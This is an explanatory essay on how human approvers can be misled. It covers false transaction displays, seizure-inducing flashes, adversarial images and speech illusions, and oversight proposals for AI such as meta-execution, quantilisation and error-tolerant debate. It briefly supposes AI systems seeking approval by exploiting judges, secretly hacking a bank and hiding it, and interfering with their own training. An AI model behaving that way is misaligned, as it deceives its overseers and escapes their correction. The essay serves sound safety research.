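The most direct remedy for a false display is a second display that the same attacker can't control. For a digital signature, the best place for it is the signing device, because that device receives the exact data to be signed. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware wallets that show this data on their own screens, which can protect a signer even if an attacker has complete control of her laptop. Two web pages fed by the same server wouldn't provide this protection, even if they looked different.

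The second display must also be readable. The wallet industry has a standard, EIP-712, that lets a device show an instruction as labelled fields instead of raw data. It would have helped only partly at Bybit, because the instruction contained another instruction, which the standard doesn't translate. The device could label the outer fields correctly and still show the harmful part as a string of characters. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said making transactions easier to verify was a challenge for the whole industry, and that the Safe team had promised to lead work on it.

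Rivas and colleagues suggest avoiding the translation problem by giving the account fewer abilities. Bybit needed its cold wallet mostly for ordinary transfers, but the wallet could also run arbitrary outside programs. A wallet limited to transfers could have displayed any instruction in a line or two, with details such as the amount and destination, and could not have carried out the attackers' instruction. Citibank could similarly have given staff a way to pay interest alone, without first pretending that Revlon had repaid the loan.

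Software can also make some comparisons that people do badly. According to Rivas and colleagues, the signatures Safe's service received did not match the accompanying transfer, because the signers had unknowingly signed something else. A program can immediately detect such a mismatch, which a human can't see, and Safe appears to have added this check after the theft. The researchers also suggest that a company run its own service to check each signed transaction against preset rules, such as which addresses may receive money. This service doesn't use the web page, so a false page can't affect its checks, although it would still enforce a badly written rule.

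Citibank's comparison of debits and credits provided a second source of evidence and quickly exposed the mistake, but staff didn't run the comparison until the morning after the money had left. A bank could run a similar comparison before releasing unusually large payments, though this would delay them somewhat. Checking before release matters even more for a cryptocurrency exchange, which can't recover money stolen by North Korea through the courts.

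## Images and sounds that make perception fail

An accurate display can also do harm, because people's eyes and brains may react to it in ways unrelated to its meaning. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television depicted an explosion with large red and blue fields that alternated 12 times a second for about four seconds. Afterwards 685 children went to hospital, and more people sought medical help that night after news reports showed the clip. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) cites an official report that over 10% of all viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness.

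*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* puts the number of children who had seizures in the hundreds, which is a separate count from hospital visits. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of the cases were first seizures, so most of these families had no reason to keep the child away from the screen.

People with photosensitive epilepsy, about one in 4,000, can have a seizure when flashing makes enough cells in the visual part of the brain fire together in rhythm. A larger flashing area sets off more cells. Deep red light is especially risky because it excites one of the eye's three types of colour receptor without the other two damping the response. The red and blue fields in the *Pokémon* sequence differed only slightly in brightness, so someone checking for bright flashes might have approved it. Britain had introduced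 guidelines after a noodle advertisement caused seizures in at least three people in 1993, but regulators added red flashes as a risk only after the *Pokémon* broadcast.

The television set mattered too. Researchers later examined the sets of 13 photosensitive children and found that the sets of those who had seizures during the episode gave off more deep red light than the others.

A trial screening would probably not have revealed the danger. If the producers had shown the episode to 1,000 randomly chosen people, there would have been a 78% chance that none of them had photosensitive epilepsy. The broadcast reached about 4.6 million households, and even with only one viewer in each, about 1,150 viewers would have had the condition.

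### Limits on flashing

Japan restricted flashing in broadcasts after the incident. Most guidelines now allow no more than three flashes in any second if the flashing covers more than a quarter of the screen and involves a large enough change in brightness or a deep red. Japan still allows five a second for up to two seconds when the change in brightness is moderate.

Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a model of how well such limits protect people who would respond to the most provocative flicker on a 60-inch television. The limit on area alone would leave 39% of them at risk, the limit on brightness alone 7%, and all the limits together 0.1%. The last figure assumes the risk factors are independent, which is uncertain because experimenters have mostly varied one at a time. But *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that fewer seizures in Japan were attributed to television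 after the rules came in, which fits the model.

Few human vulnerabilities have such a precise remedy. Viewers don't have to change, and software can check a video against the rules, but someone still has to run the check. Between 2005 and 2021 the British regulator Ofcom found 30 broadcasts that exceeded its limits, and viewers had made 80% of the complaints that led to these findings. The rules also cover only some things that flash. The article on pens describes two children who had seizures after using pens with flashing red lights, and Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, warn that virtual reality headsets, short videos and buildings covered in lights produce stimuli that no broadcasting code was written to cover.

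Some people have used flashing images to attack people with epilepsy. In 2008 attackers posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, and the journalist Eichenwald later had a seizure when he opened a threatening message containing a flashing image. Looking away is an unreliable defence, because a person takes at least 160 milliseconds to react, and by then a fast video has shown nine frames. Sending flashing images with intent to harm someone with epilepsy has been a crime in Britain since 2023.

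A seizure is a physical harm rather than a mistaken judgement, and someone having one does not approve anything. The seizure could still lead to a wrong approval if the procedure treats silence as consent, for example by releasing a payment unless somebody objects within ten minutes.

### Pictures altered to fool neural networks

The *Pokémon* sequence was an accident, but researchers have since used neural networks to search for pictures that people misperceive. They started from a known weakness of the networks, which may label a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice. A program finds the change by calculating how to adjust each pixel to increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

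Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such alterations also affect people. They used ten networks at once to build the alterations, because an alteration that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the pictures towards the edges before the networks processed them, much as the human eye does. The networks stood in for human vision, although they had learned from labelled photographs, not from people's choices in experiments.

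The 38 participants judged photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. Some photographs had an alteration that pushed networks towards the wrong answer. It changed each colour value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which was enough for people to notice. Participants made more mistakes on these photographs than on the originals.

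Any added pattern makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tried adding each alteration upside down. This kept the same amount of light and dark detail but no longer lined it up with the picture. The flipped alterations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes when the alteration was upright. This was true in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of categories they judged. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the difference in error rates at four to nine percentage points.

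The flipped version is an imperfect control because an alteration that lines up with the picture may hide details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one may hide something unimportant. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect. When their participants had unlimited time to look at altered pictures of cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control.

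Elsayed and colleagues ran a second test that deals with this problem better. They showed people an image of, for example, an aeroplane and made them call it a cat or a dog. The alteration, now of size 40, favoured one of the two answers. Hiding details of the aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer "dog", but they chose the favoured answer more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was clear when people answered quickly and too weak to distinguish from chance when they answered slowly.

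People without a time limit generally still recognised what the altered photographs showed. The images therefore fit the definition of a bad input well, since the same people reject their first answer once they have looked properly. But Guan and Valiant (2019) object in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* that some of the pictures look like blends of two categories. Picking the wrong category for such a picture is less surprising than a true illusion, because the picture is a borderline case.

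### A small bias without a time limit

Researchers disagreed about how similarly people and neural networks respond to altered images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which label a machine will give. Guessing the label is different from being fooled, because someone can see how a machine might mistake a pattern for a cat without seeing a cat herself. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell to near chance when they controlled for details such as the experimenters' choice of images and possible answers.

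Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making the alterations much smaller and giving people unlimited time. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and said which looked more like, for example, a cat. Each colour value changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255, depending on the trial. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

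The most convincing of the three experiments used photographs that showed neither of the objects participants were asked about. One version of an omelette photograph might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices shifted with the question, towards the version that pushed networks to that label. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture wouldn't explain this shift, because it would have led to the same choice for both questions.

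The shift was small. Across the three experiments, people chose the version the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alteration in the omelette experiment, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images selected it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when naming what a single altered picture showed.

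A shift from 50% to 52% would be too small to detect in one person's work. Someone choosing at random in 100 comparisons would pick the favoured version 52 or more times about 38% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons, 5,200 choices for one version would be four standard errors above an even split, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A reward model trained on many people's comparisons could therefore learn a preference that none of them knew they had. But nobody has tested this, and the effect may disappear when two outputs differ in a way the raters care about.

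The kind of network used to make the alterations also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from two equally accurate networks with different designs, and participants more often chose those from the network that relied more on shape. People also rely heavily on shape, so alterations may work better on people as networks come to process images more like people do.

### Alterations that change what people see

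In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect using robust networks, which are trained to give the right answer on pictures altered to fool them.

They measured the size of an alteration by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each value ran from 0 to 1. On this measure, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise a picture after random changes of up to about 30. An alteration of size 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, would change each by about 20 levels out of 255. That is slightly more than the largest alteration Veerabadran and colleagues used, and less than those Elsayed and colleagues used.

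In an online experiment, 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and sorted them into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When a robust network guided an alteration of size 30, people failed to name the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. These figures include a correction for careless answers. With photographs collected from the internet and social media, people chose the target category 55% of the time. Alterations guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of mixing in a real picture of the target category within the same size limit.

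Training a network to resist small alterations made it more useful for finding alterations that change what people see. An ordinary network can be fooled by patterns that mean nothing to people, but once training has removed those weaknesses, the alterations that still work have to use features that people also respond to. People were still less sensitive than the networks trained this way, and needed alterations about twice as large for the same disruption.

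The disruption was about as strong when people saw the picture for 800 milliseconds as for 100, so more time might not have helped much. But no one got a minute to study the picture, so the result doesn't show that people would keep giving the wrong answer on reflection.

It is also debatable whether the answers were wrong. If a photograph of a dog has been altered to have the eyes, ears and fur of a cat, "cat" may be a good description of the picture. It would be a mistake only if the question were what stood in front of the camera. An insurance assessor looking at a photograph of a damaged car has to answer that question, but a forger with ordinary editing software can already deceive her. The new finding is that a network can locate such a small change without any data on how people respond to altered pictures.

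The same method may be adaptable to particular viewers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes making images that lie on the boundary between two of a network's categories and are intended to look different to different people. It also reports that limited data on people's responses were enough to align a network's predictions with differences between individuals. If that holds up, someone who has watched an approver classify pictures for a while might be able to choose images that that approver in particular will misread.

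### How much ordinary speech can become an illusion

These experiments show that bad inputs exist, but they give little evidence of how common such inputs are. Guan and Valiant estimated this for speech using the McGurk effect, in which the movements of a speaker's lips change what a listener hears. If a recording of "baa" accompanies a video of someone mouthing "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa", even when they know about the trick.

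The researchers found ten consonant sounds that the wrong lip movements could disguise. They then sampled 200 words from a collection of novels, choosing common words more often, and found that 147 contained at least one of these sounds. They paired the correct recording of each of these 147 words with a video of the speaker mouthing a slightly different word. Twenty listeners misheard 10.0% of the words when they only listened and 24.8% when they also watched the video. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

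Altered videos also made people mishear sentences, even though sentences give a listener more context. The researchers selected about 30 promising sentences from a random sample of short sentences in *Little Women* and showed videos of them to 1,306 people online. The error rate was 13.4% with the original videos and 32.8% with the altered ones. Some people heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates", and "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday".

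The altered video raised the error rate by more than 10 points in 23 of the sentences. These were either 8% or 11.5% of the random sample, whose size the paper gives as 300 in one place and 200 in another. Either figure is probably too low for this speaker and these listeners, because the researchers didn't test the sentences that looked less promising. The share might differ for other speakers and listeners, since the illusion depends on both.

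This is a very high density by the standards of software. A tester who tried a few dozen random sentences would probably find several that worked. But the person making the video has little control over the result. Listeners misheard "I can't bear saints" in at least three different ways, and most people still understood the average altered sentence. Guan and Valiant add that their videos are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because a mismatched video is more than a slight change to an ordinary one.

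They worry that an attacker with a screen near an emergency loudspeaker could use the illusion to make people mishear a genuine announcement. This is one of the few situations where the illusion would be useful. On a video call, an attacker who can replace the picture can usually replace the sound too, and so doesn't need the illusion.

A different illusion seems to be much rarer, but Guan and Valiant quickly found new examples. In 2018 a recording of the word "Laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "Yanny" instead, and both groups were confident. To find out whether it was a one-off, Guan and Valiant took 5,000 words, picked the 50 whose mix of high and low frequencies most resembled that of "Laurel", slowed the recordings down and weakened the low frequencies. They listened to all 50 and played the best five to 15 people, who disagreed about all five. For one recording,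 five people correctly heard "worlds", four heard "yikes" or something similar, and six heard "nights" or "lights".

The researchers doubt that most words can produce this effect. But because they knew what to look for, they had to listen to only 1% of the candidates, so even if such words are rare, that offers little protection.

### From a changed perception to a decision

None of this work has produced an image or phrase that makes people take whatever decision an attacker wants. In the image experiments, participants chose between a few answers the researchers supplied, and altering an image could only make one of those answers more likely. Their choices also had no consequences for them.

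A change in what someone sees leads to a wrong approval only if her decision depends on it. An airport screener who has a few seconds for each bag might let a knife through if an altered image made it look like an umbrella. To get a bank official to approve a false transfer, an attacker has to affect what she believes about the customer, the amount and the receiving account, but the networks in these experiments had learned only to recognise objects. Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both suggest that an altered photograph might make a politician look more trustworthy, which would be closer to influencing a decision, but neither team tested this.

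The lack of such an image is only moderate evidence that none exists, because these researchers were studying perception and did not look for one. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since their networks are imperfect models of human vision. With a better model, researchers might well find smaller alterations that work on more people. But it would still model only what people see, and a decision to approve something usually draws on much more. Like the image in *Snow Crash*, the *Pokémon* sequence acted on the brain regardless of meaning, but an attacker can't use a seizure to choose what someone will approve.

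## Proposals for making judgement harder to exploit

The limits on flashing work because researchers know which videos are dangerous and a program can check for them. Nobody has a similar description of the arguments, threats and screens that lead an approver to a wrong answer. Christiano therefore wanted a procedure that would remove an approver's vulnerabilities without anyone having to identify them. Other researchers have accepted that vulnerabilities will remain, and have tried to limit how hard a system searches for approval or to design procedures that still work when the approver is sometimes wrong.

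### Security amplification

Each round of security amplification starts from a policy, meaning any settled way of responding to inputs, such as a particular person answering questions. The goal is to use it to build another policy whose bad inputs are much harder to find. The new policy may be far slower; Christiano allows it a day to answer if the original takes a second. Developers then train a fast AI system on the slow policy's answers, and that system serves as the starting policy for the next round. If each round made bad inputs ten times as hard to find, six rounds would make them a million times as hard.

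An overseer would still have to check that the system in training was behaving as intended. The person also has to be fairly secure to begin with, since the method can't help someone who fails on a noticeable share of random inputs.

Adding more people doesn't protect against an argument that would persuade all of them. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. If each copy has a one in a million chance per day of turning against the group, the others can keep it in check, because two copies will hardly ever turn on the same day. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade the others who hear it. As with the misleading backflip, a majority vote doesn't help because the copies all make the same error. Christiano's solution was to arrange the work so that no copy hears the whole argument.

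### Deciding without seeing the whole input

He called this arrangement meta-execution. It represents everything as short messages, which can contain pointers to other messages. A person working on a message sees its text but not the messages it points to. She can open a pointer, ask a fresh copy of herself a question, or reply to whoever asked her.

Suppose a bank receives a long email asking for a transfer. One copy of the approver reads only "What should the bank do about request [A] from customer [B]?" She asks another copy whether [A] names an account that [B] has paid before. That copy asks others to find the account number and search the records. Some copy has to read each part of the email, but no copy reads all of it, and the one who makes the decision sees mostly messages from other copies. The attacker controls only the email. The copies who write the messages try to leave out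 anything that might make the next reader fail, so the attack has to get past them.

Christiano illustrated this with an invented weakness, a "magic phrase". Suppose a person fails badly whenever she encounters the words "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, three copies of her could each read one word. Another copy would learn only that the sentence denies that someone is doing activity [C], and could ask whatever she needed to know about [C]. The group could then understand a sentence that no member had read in full. This would help even if merely thinking of the phrase made her fail. In that case, even the letters "not playing so" would be dangerous, because she might guess the rest.

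The copies might still produce the magic phrase by accident when they write to each other. Christiano suggested that they vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily force them to write any particular unusual phrase. If accidents remain rare, the group can repeat the work and compare the answers. These measures wouldn't help if the phrase were a common one, such as "one more", because the copies would write it too often.

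Reading every letter word by word would be extremely slow, but the work can be split across rounds of amplification, with one round dividing messages into sentences and another dividing sentences into words.

Some judgements can't be divided into steps. Someone may have a strong reaction to a thought experiment within twenty seconds and be unable to say where it came from. Christiano's example of a "broken intuition" is a person who panics and gives an irrational answer when she considers a scenario about simulations and torture. An attacker could construct a case that exploits that reaction. The other copies can't examine the intuition, but they can change the details of the question, compare her reactions to similar cases and look for reasons to distrust her in this one. They can also treat her reaction as one piece of evidence among several.

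Christiano wasn't sure on what grounds anyone would call an intuition a vulnerability if it passed all these tests. That seems reasonable for questions of value, but less so for questions of fact. The offset tiles, for example, look crooked in nearly every variation. The tests can reveal an unstable intuition, but they can't reveal a consistently wrong one unless the copies also have something like a spirit level.

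Arguments are harder to deal with than phrases, because someone eventually has to decide whether the argument is sound. A copy might judge whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without opening all three pointers, while other copies judge each part. A false argument that survives every review could defeat this approach. If one exists, attacking the amplified system is never harder than finding that argument. If finding it takes a trillion attempts, even a hundred rounds of amplification can't make a successful attack take more than that.

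Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project. This made him significantly more optimistic about claims like these, although he doubted that the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. In a note he later added to his 2016 essay, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

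### Whether the smallest questions are safe

People eventually have to stop dividing questions, and the questions that remain must be too simple to contain an attack. To make "simple" precise, Christiano imagined picking questions at random in a wide variety of sensible ways. If a question comes up with probability µ, its complexity is −log µ, so rarer questions count as more complex. He hoped that the simplest attack on a person would be more complex than the smallest questions the group needs to ask.

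Dividing a question usually makes it simpler in this sense because many questions can share the same piece. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could help answer whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose half of all random questions are pieces of other random questions, and each question has 16 pieces. Every question then adds 1/32 of its probability to that of each piece, so a piece is more common than the question it came from if more than 32 equally common questions lead to it. If someone could easily guess the original question from the piece, this argument doesn't show that the piece is simpler.

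Researchers could partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano calculated that ten people, each writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours, would produce about two million a year. If they tried to write dangerous questions, he suspected they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random selection would. A test equivalent to 100 million random questions therefore looked feasible, and he would have been surprised if it had found an attack on a careful overseer. He felt "pretty unsafe" about 10^30 questions and didn't know where between these two numbers attacks would begin to appear. These were guesses about a thoughtful researcher who had heard about every known problem, so they are weak evidence about a hurried contractor.

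### What people lose when they divide a task

Dai pointed out that some knowledge is available only to people who see a whole task. Someone who learned French by hearing and reading it may translate a sentence well without being able to state the rules she uses. She can't use that knowledge if no one is allowed to see the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that, after enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only suggest using a dictionary.

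Christiano proposed to continue dividing tasks anyway. This would produce an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common questions. That is ten times the 100 million questions he felt fairly safe about, and the rarest would come up at most once in a billion draws. The system could try to recover lost abilities by learning from texts and people outside it. It remained an open question whether many copies of this overseer could solve arbitrarily difficult problems.

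Dai thought the loss would be worse than Christiano suggested, because people also use knowledge they can't put into words to work out what someone means, or how to help them while leaving them in control. An overseer without that knowledge would take requests too literally. For example, an AI system asked to make money might secretly hack into a bank without recognising that its user would consider this wrong. Learning from outside people brings back the original problem, because showing them large pieces of a task risks corrupting them. Small pieces may not draw out the knowledge the system needs.

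Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence, which a capable system could probably avoid and the user could still correct. He would count it as a failure of alignment if the system hid the break-in because it knew the user would object. This answers part of Dai's worry, but telling the two kinds of failure apart may take the kind of understanding that people lose when they divide a task.

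In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name refers to John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. If none of the clerks knows what the bureaucracy as a whole is doing, their good intentions can't steer it. Yudkowsky expected the bureaucracy to exploit its clerks if it became much smarter than them and learned to seek their approval, since people "are not secure systems".

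Christiano agreed that a group can behave badly even if every member means well. One copy might ask what the user wants, and another might then ask which action is best according to that description. Both questions seem harmless, but together they lead to a strong search for actions that fit an imperfect description of the user's values, much like the search for approval that makes bad inputs dangerous. He thought a careful overseer could learn to avoid such questions once researchers better understood which kinds of search cause trouble.

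He thought experiments were needed to find out how much thinking people can divide in this way. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) found that AI judges were often harder to fool when each checked only a few requirements, although every judge still saw the whole submission.

### Limiting how hard a system searches

A system can also avoid many bad inputs by not searching for the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her method, quantilisation. The system starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how good it expects them to be, then picks one at random from the top share,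 q, of that distribution.

Suppose a charity wants a fundraising letter, and the base distribution consists of letters that people might ordinarily write. One letter in 10,000 would get the approver's highest score because of a false claim she wouldn't notice. A system that always picks the highest-scoring letter will send that one every time. A system with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring letters in every 10,000, so it sends the misleading one 1% of the time.

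In general, choosing only from the top share q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If bad actions have a combined probability of e in that distribution, the chance of choosing one is at most e/q. Here that is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are bad or why the approver likes them.

The rule also limits average harm. On average, picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm as picking from the whole base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. Best-of-n sampling with 100 candidates gives nearly the same protection as q = 0.01, since the chance that the pool contains the misleading letter is also about 1%. A developer who already uses best-of-n could get much of the benefit by keeping n small.

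The limit applies equally to very good actions. If only one letter in 10,000 is brilliant, a system with q = 0.01 will send a brilliant letter at most 1% of the time. Setting q to 0.0001 would let the system choose it every time, but e/q would then be 1, so the rule would no longer protect against the misleading letter. Quantilisation works best when good actions are fairly common and bad ones much rarer. It helps least on hard problems, where people most want a strong search and where, by the expression e/(e + h), outputs that fool the approver are most likely to be chosen, even if the approver only answers yes or no.

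The limit also depends on the base distribution. If that distribution comes from a model that has already learned to exploit its raters, e may be large. With e at 2% and q at 1%, the limit exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is that small risks accumulate. A 1% risk of a bad choice may be acceptable for one letter, but over 100 independent decisions it becomes a 63% chance of at least one bad choice. A designer could apply the limit to a whole plan instead of each step, but this would restrict the system more severely, because it would have to choose among complete plans that people might ordinarily follow.

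One objection to earlier proposals for systems that aim only for a good enough result was that building a maximiser is often a very effective way to achieve such a result. A quantiliser is less likely to build one if doing so is very unusual under its base distribution. But as AI agents become common, people may delegate to powerful optimisers every day, and a base distribution that reflects what people do would then no longer provide this protection.

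### A debate that allows for human error

Quantilisation protects an approver by limiting the search. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, suggested a way to let two AI debaters search as hard as they could in front of a judge who makes systematic errors.

Irving treated the human judge as an oracle that the debaters can question. The judge may answer wrongly on at most a share e of the questions in some stated distribution, and nobody needs to know which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Irving would let Bob pick a set of questions making up at most a share e of the distribution, and replace the judge's answer with any he likes whenever the debate uses one of them.

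Letting a debater change the judge's answers can keep an opponent from exploiting the judge's errors. Suppose Alice's claim is false and she can win only because the judge is wrong about certain questions. Bob can pick those questions and supply the right answers, and Alice loses, as she would in front of a judge who made no errors. Bob doesn't have to be honest for this to work, as long as he wants to win and knows where the errors are.

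This protection also makes it harder for Alice to win when she is right. Suppose the distribution contains 10,000 equally common questions and e is 0.1%, so Bob can change the answers to ten. Alice argues that a bridge is safe. If her whole case depends on whether one cable is sound, Bob changes that answer and wins. If she has 21 separate pieces of evidence and needs only a majority, she still has eleven after Bob changes ten. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which share e of the questions is answered wrongly.

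Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question separately. The organisers reset Cliff after every answer so that he can't adapt, and test him on random questions from the distribution to check that he isn't claiming too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving was also less sure what would happen when debaters have limited ability. Obfuscated arguments would probably remain a problem, since Bob can't correct an answer if he doesn't know which one is wrong.

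### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

A judge's error rate depends on which questions people ask her. Suppose she answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets ten wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. If debaters trained to win ask only those ten, her error rate becomes 100%, although her judgement hasn't changed. The phishing trial showed a milder version of this. The message about the vacation policy fooled far more people than the average email, so an attacker would have chosen it.

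Irving therefore distinguished the questions people normally receive (the natural distribution) from the questions trained debaters end up asking (the induced distribution). Researchers can always observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, but they still have to assume, or somehow show, that the judge is reliable on it.

The effect of Bob's allowance depends on which distribution the organisers use. If it covers 0.1% of ordinary questions, he can correct all ten of the judge's errors, so Alice can't win by exploiting them. But a debate about new science may consist almost entirely of questions that rarely come up in ordinary life. Bob might then be able to change every answer that matters and beat Alice even when she was right. If his allowance instead covers 0.1% of the questions in the debate, he can change only one answer in 1,000, which is far too few if the judge is wrong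 about nearly all of them.

Dai raised a similar difficulty with an example from computer science, in which the judge is not a human but an infallible adviser who knows whether any given program will eventually stop running. Alice claims that one program stops, but can't prove it without the adviser. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of all possible questions about programs, so the allowance for error lets Bob change the answer to every question that bears on it. Alice loses although her claim is true and the adviser never errs. Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy applied to human judges, but it shows that an allowance for error can make even a perfect judge useless when an argument depends on a narrow set of questions.

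He also asked how anyone could choose e, since many important questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. The replies suggested two approaches. The first, possible in some cases, is to give a sample of the questions to larger, more expert teams with more time and use their answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong. This requires knowing the distribution, and it would miss errors that the experts share with the judge.

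Alternatively, developers could raise e until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. The reply conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It gives about as much protection as possible while keeping the debates useful, but that may be less than the judge needs. If debates stop being useful at e = 1% but the judge is wrong about 2% of the questions, Bob can't correct all her errors.

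Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could check, and few such experiments exist. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of the judgements on which alignment training depends. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention and limited expertise.

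### Correlated errors in judging research

Some developers hope to use AI agents to research whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much that reveals about its safety. There is no clear standard for whether that judgement is correct, and humans may get it systematically wrong.

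If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The name would be easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to check for it.

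A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each had a 90% chance of supporting it if the model were safe and a 30% chance if it were not. After one paper, a reader who starts at even odds should put the odds of safety at three to one, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is unsafe. If the ten papers are independent, the odds after all ten are 3^10, or about 59,000, to one. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and would all have come out the same way because of it, they provide no more evidence than one paper. The chance that the model is unsafe is then still 25%, nearly 15,000 times what a reader who treated the papers as independent would calculate.

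Bybit's three signatures had the same weakness because the signers all relied on one web page. In research, the common source of error is much harder to find. Agents may share training data and weights, reviewers may share biases, and papers may use the same methods. Agents can also write far more papers than people can, which makes it harder to work out which results depend on each other. These dependencies may also change when the system changes. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

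Dividing the work among more judges doesn't solve the problem of related errors. Someone who reads only one paper can assess it perfectly and still not know that nine others rest on the same assumption. The problem would be extreme in meta-execution, whose security depends on nobody seeing too much at once. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing hard questions, including debate, have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. Some judge still has to estimate how closely the papers' errors are related, and people may well be bad at that too.

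Scientists in other fields also make shared mistakes, and later work often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because a wrong assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The argument is strongest for systems much more capable than earlier ones, because when the improvement is small, experience with the previous system should give some warning.

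The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often such failures would occur, but it suggests experiments that could. Researchers could give agents a problem that people have solved but whose solution the agents haven't seen, then check the agents' conclusions against the known result. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, also with AI assistance, would try to find them. The share of errors the second team missed would give a false positive rate for judging research, at least for errors planted on purpose.
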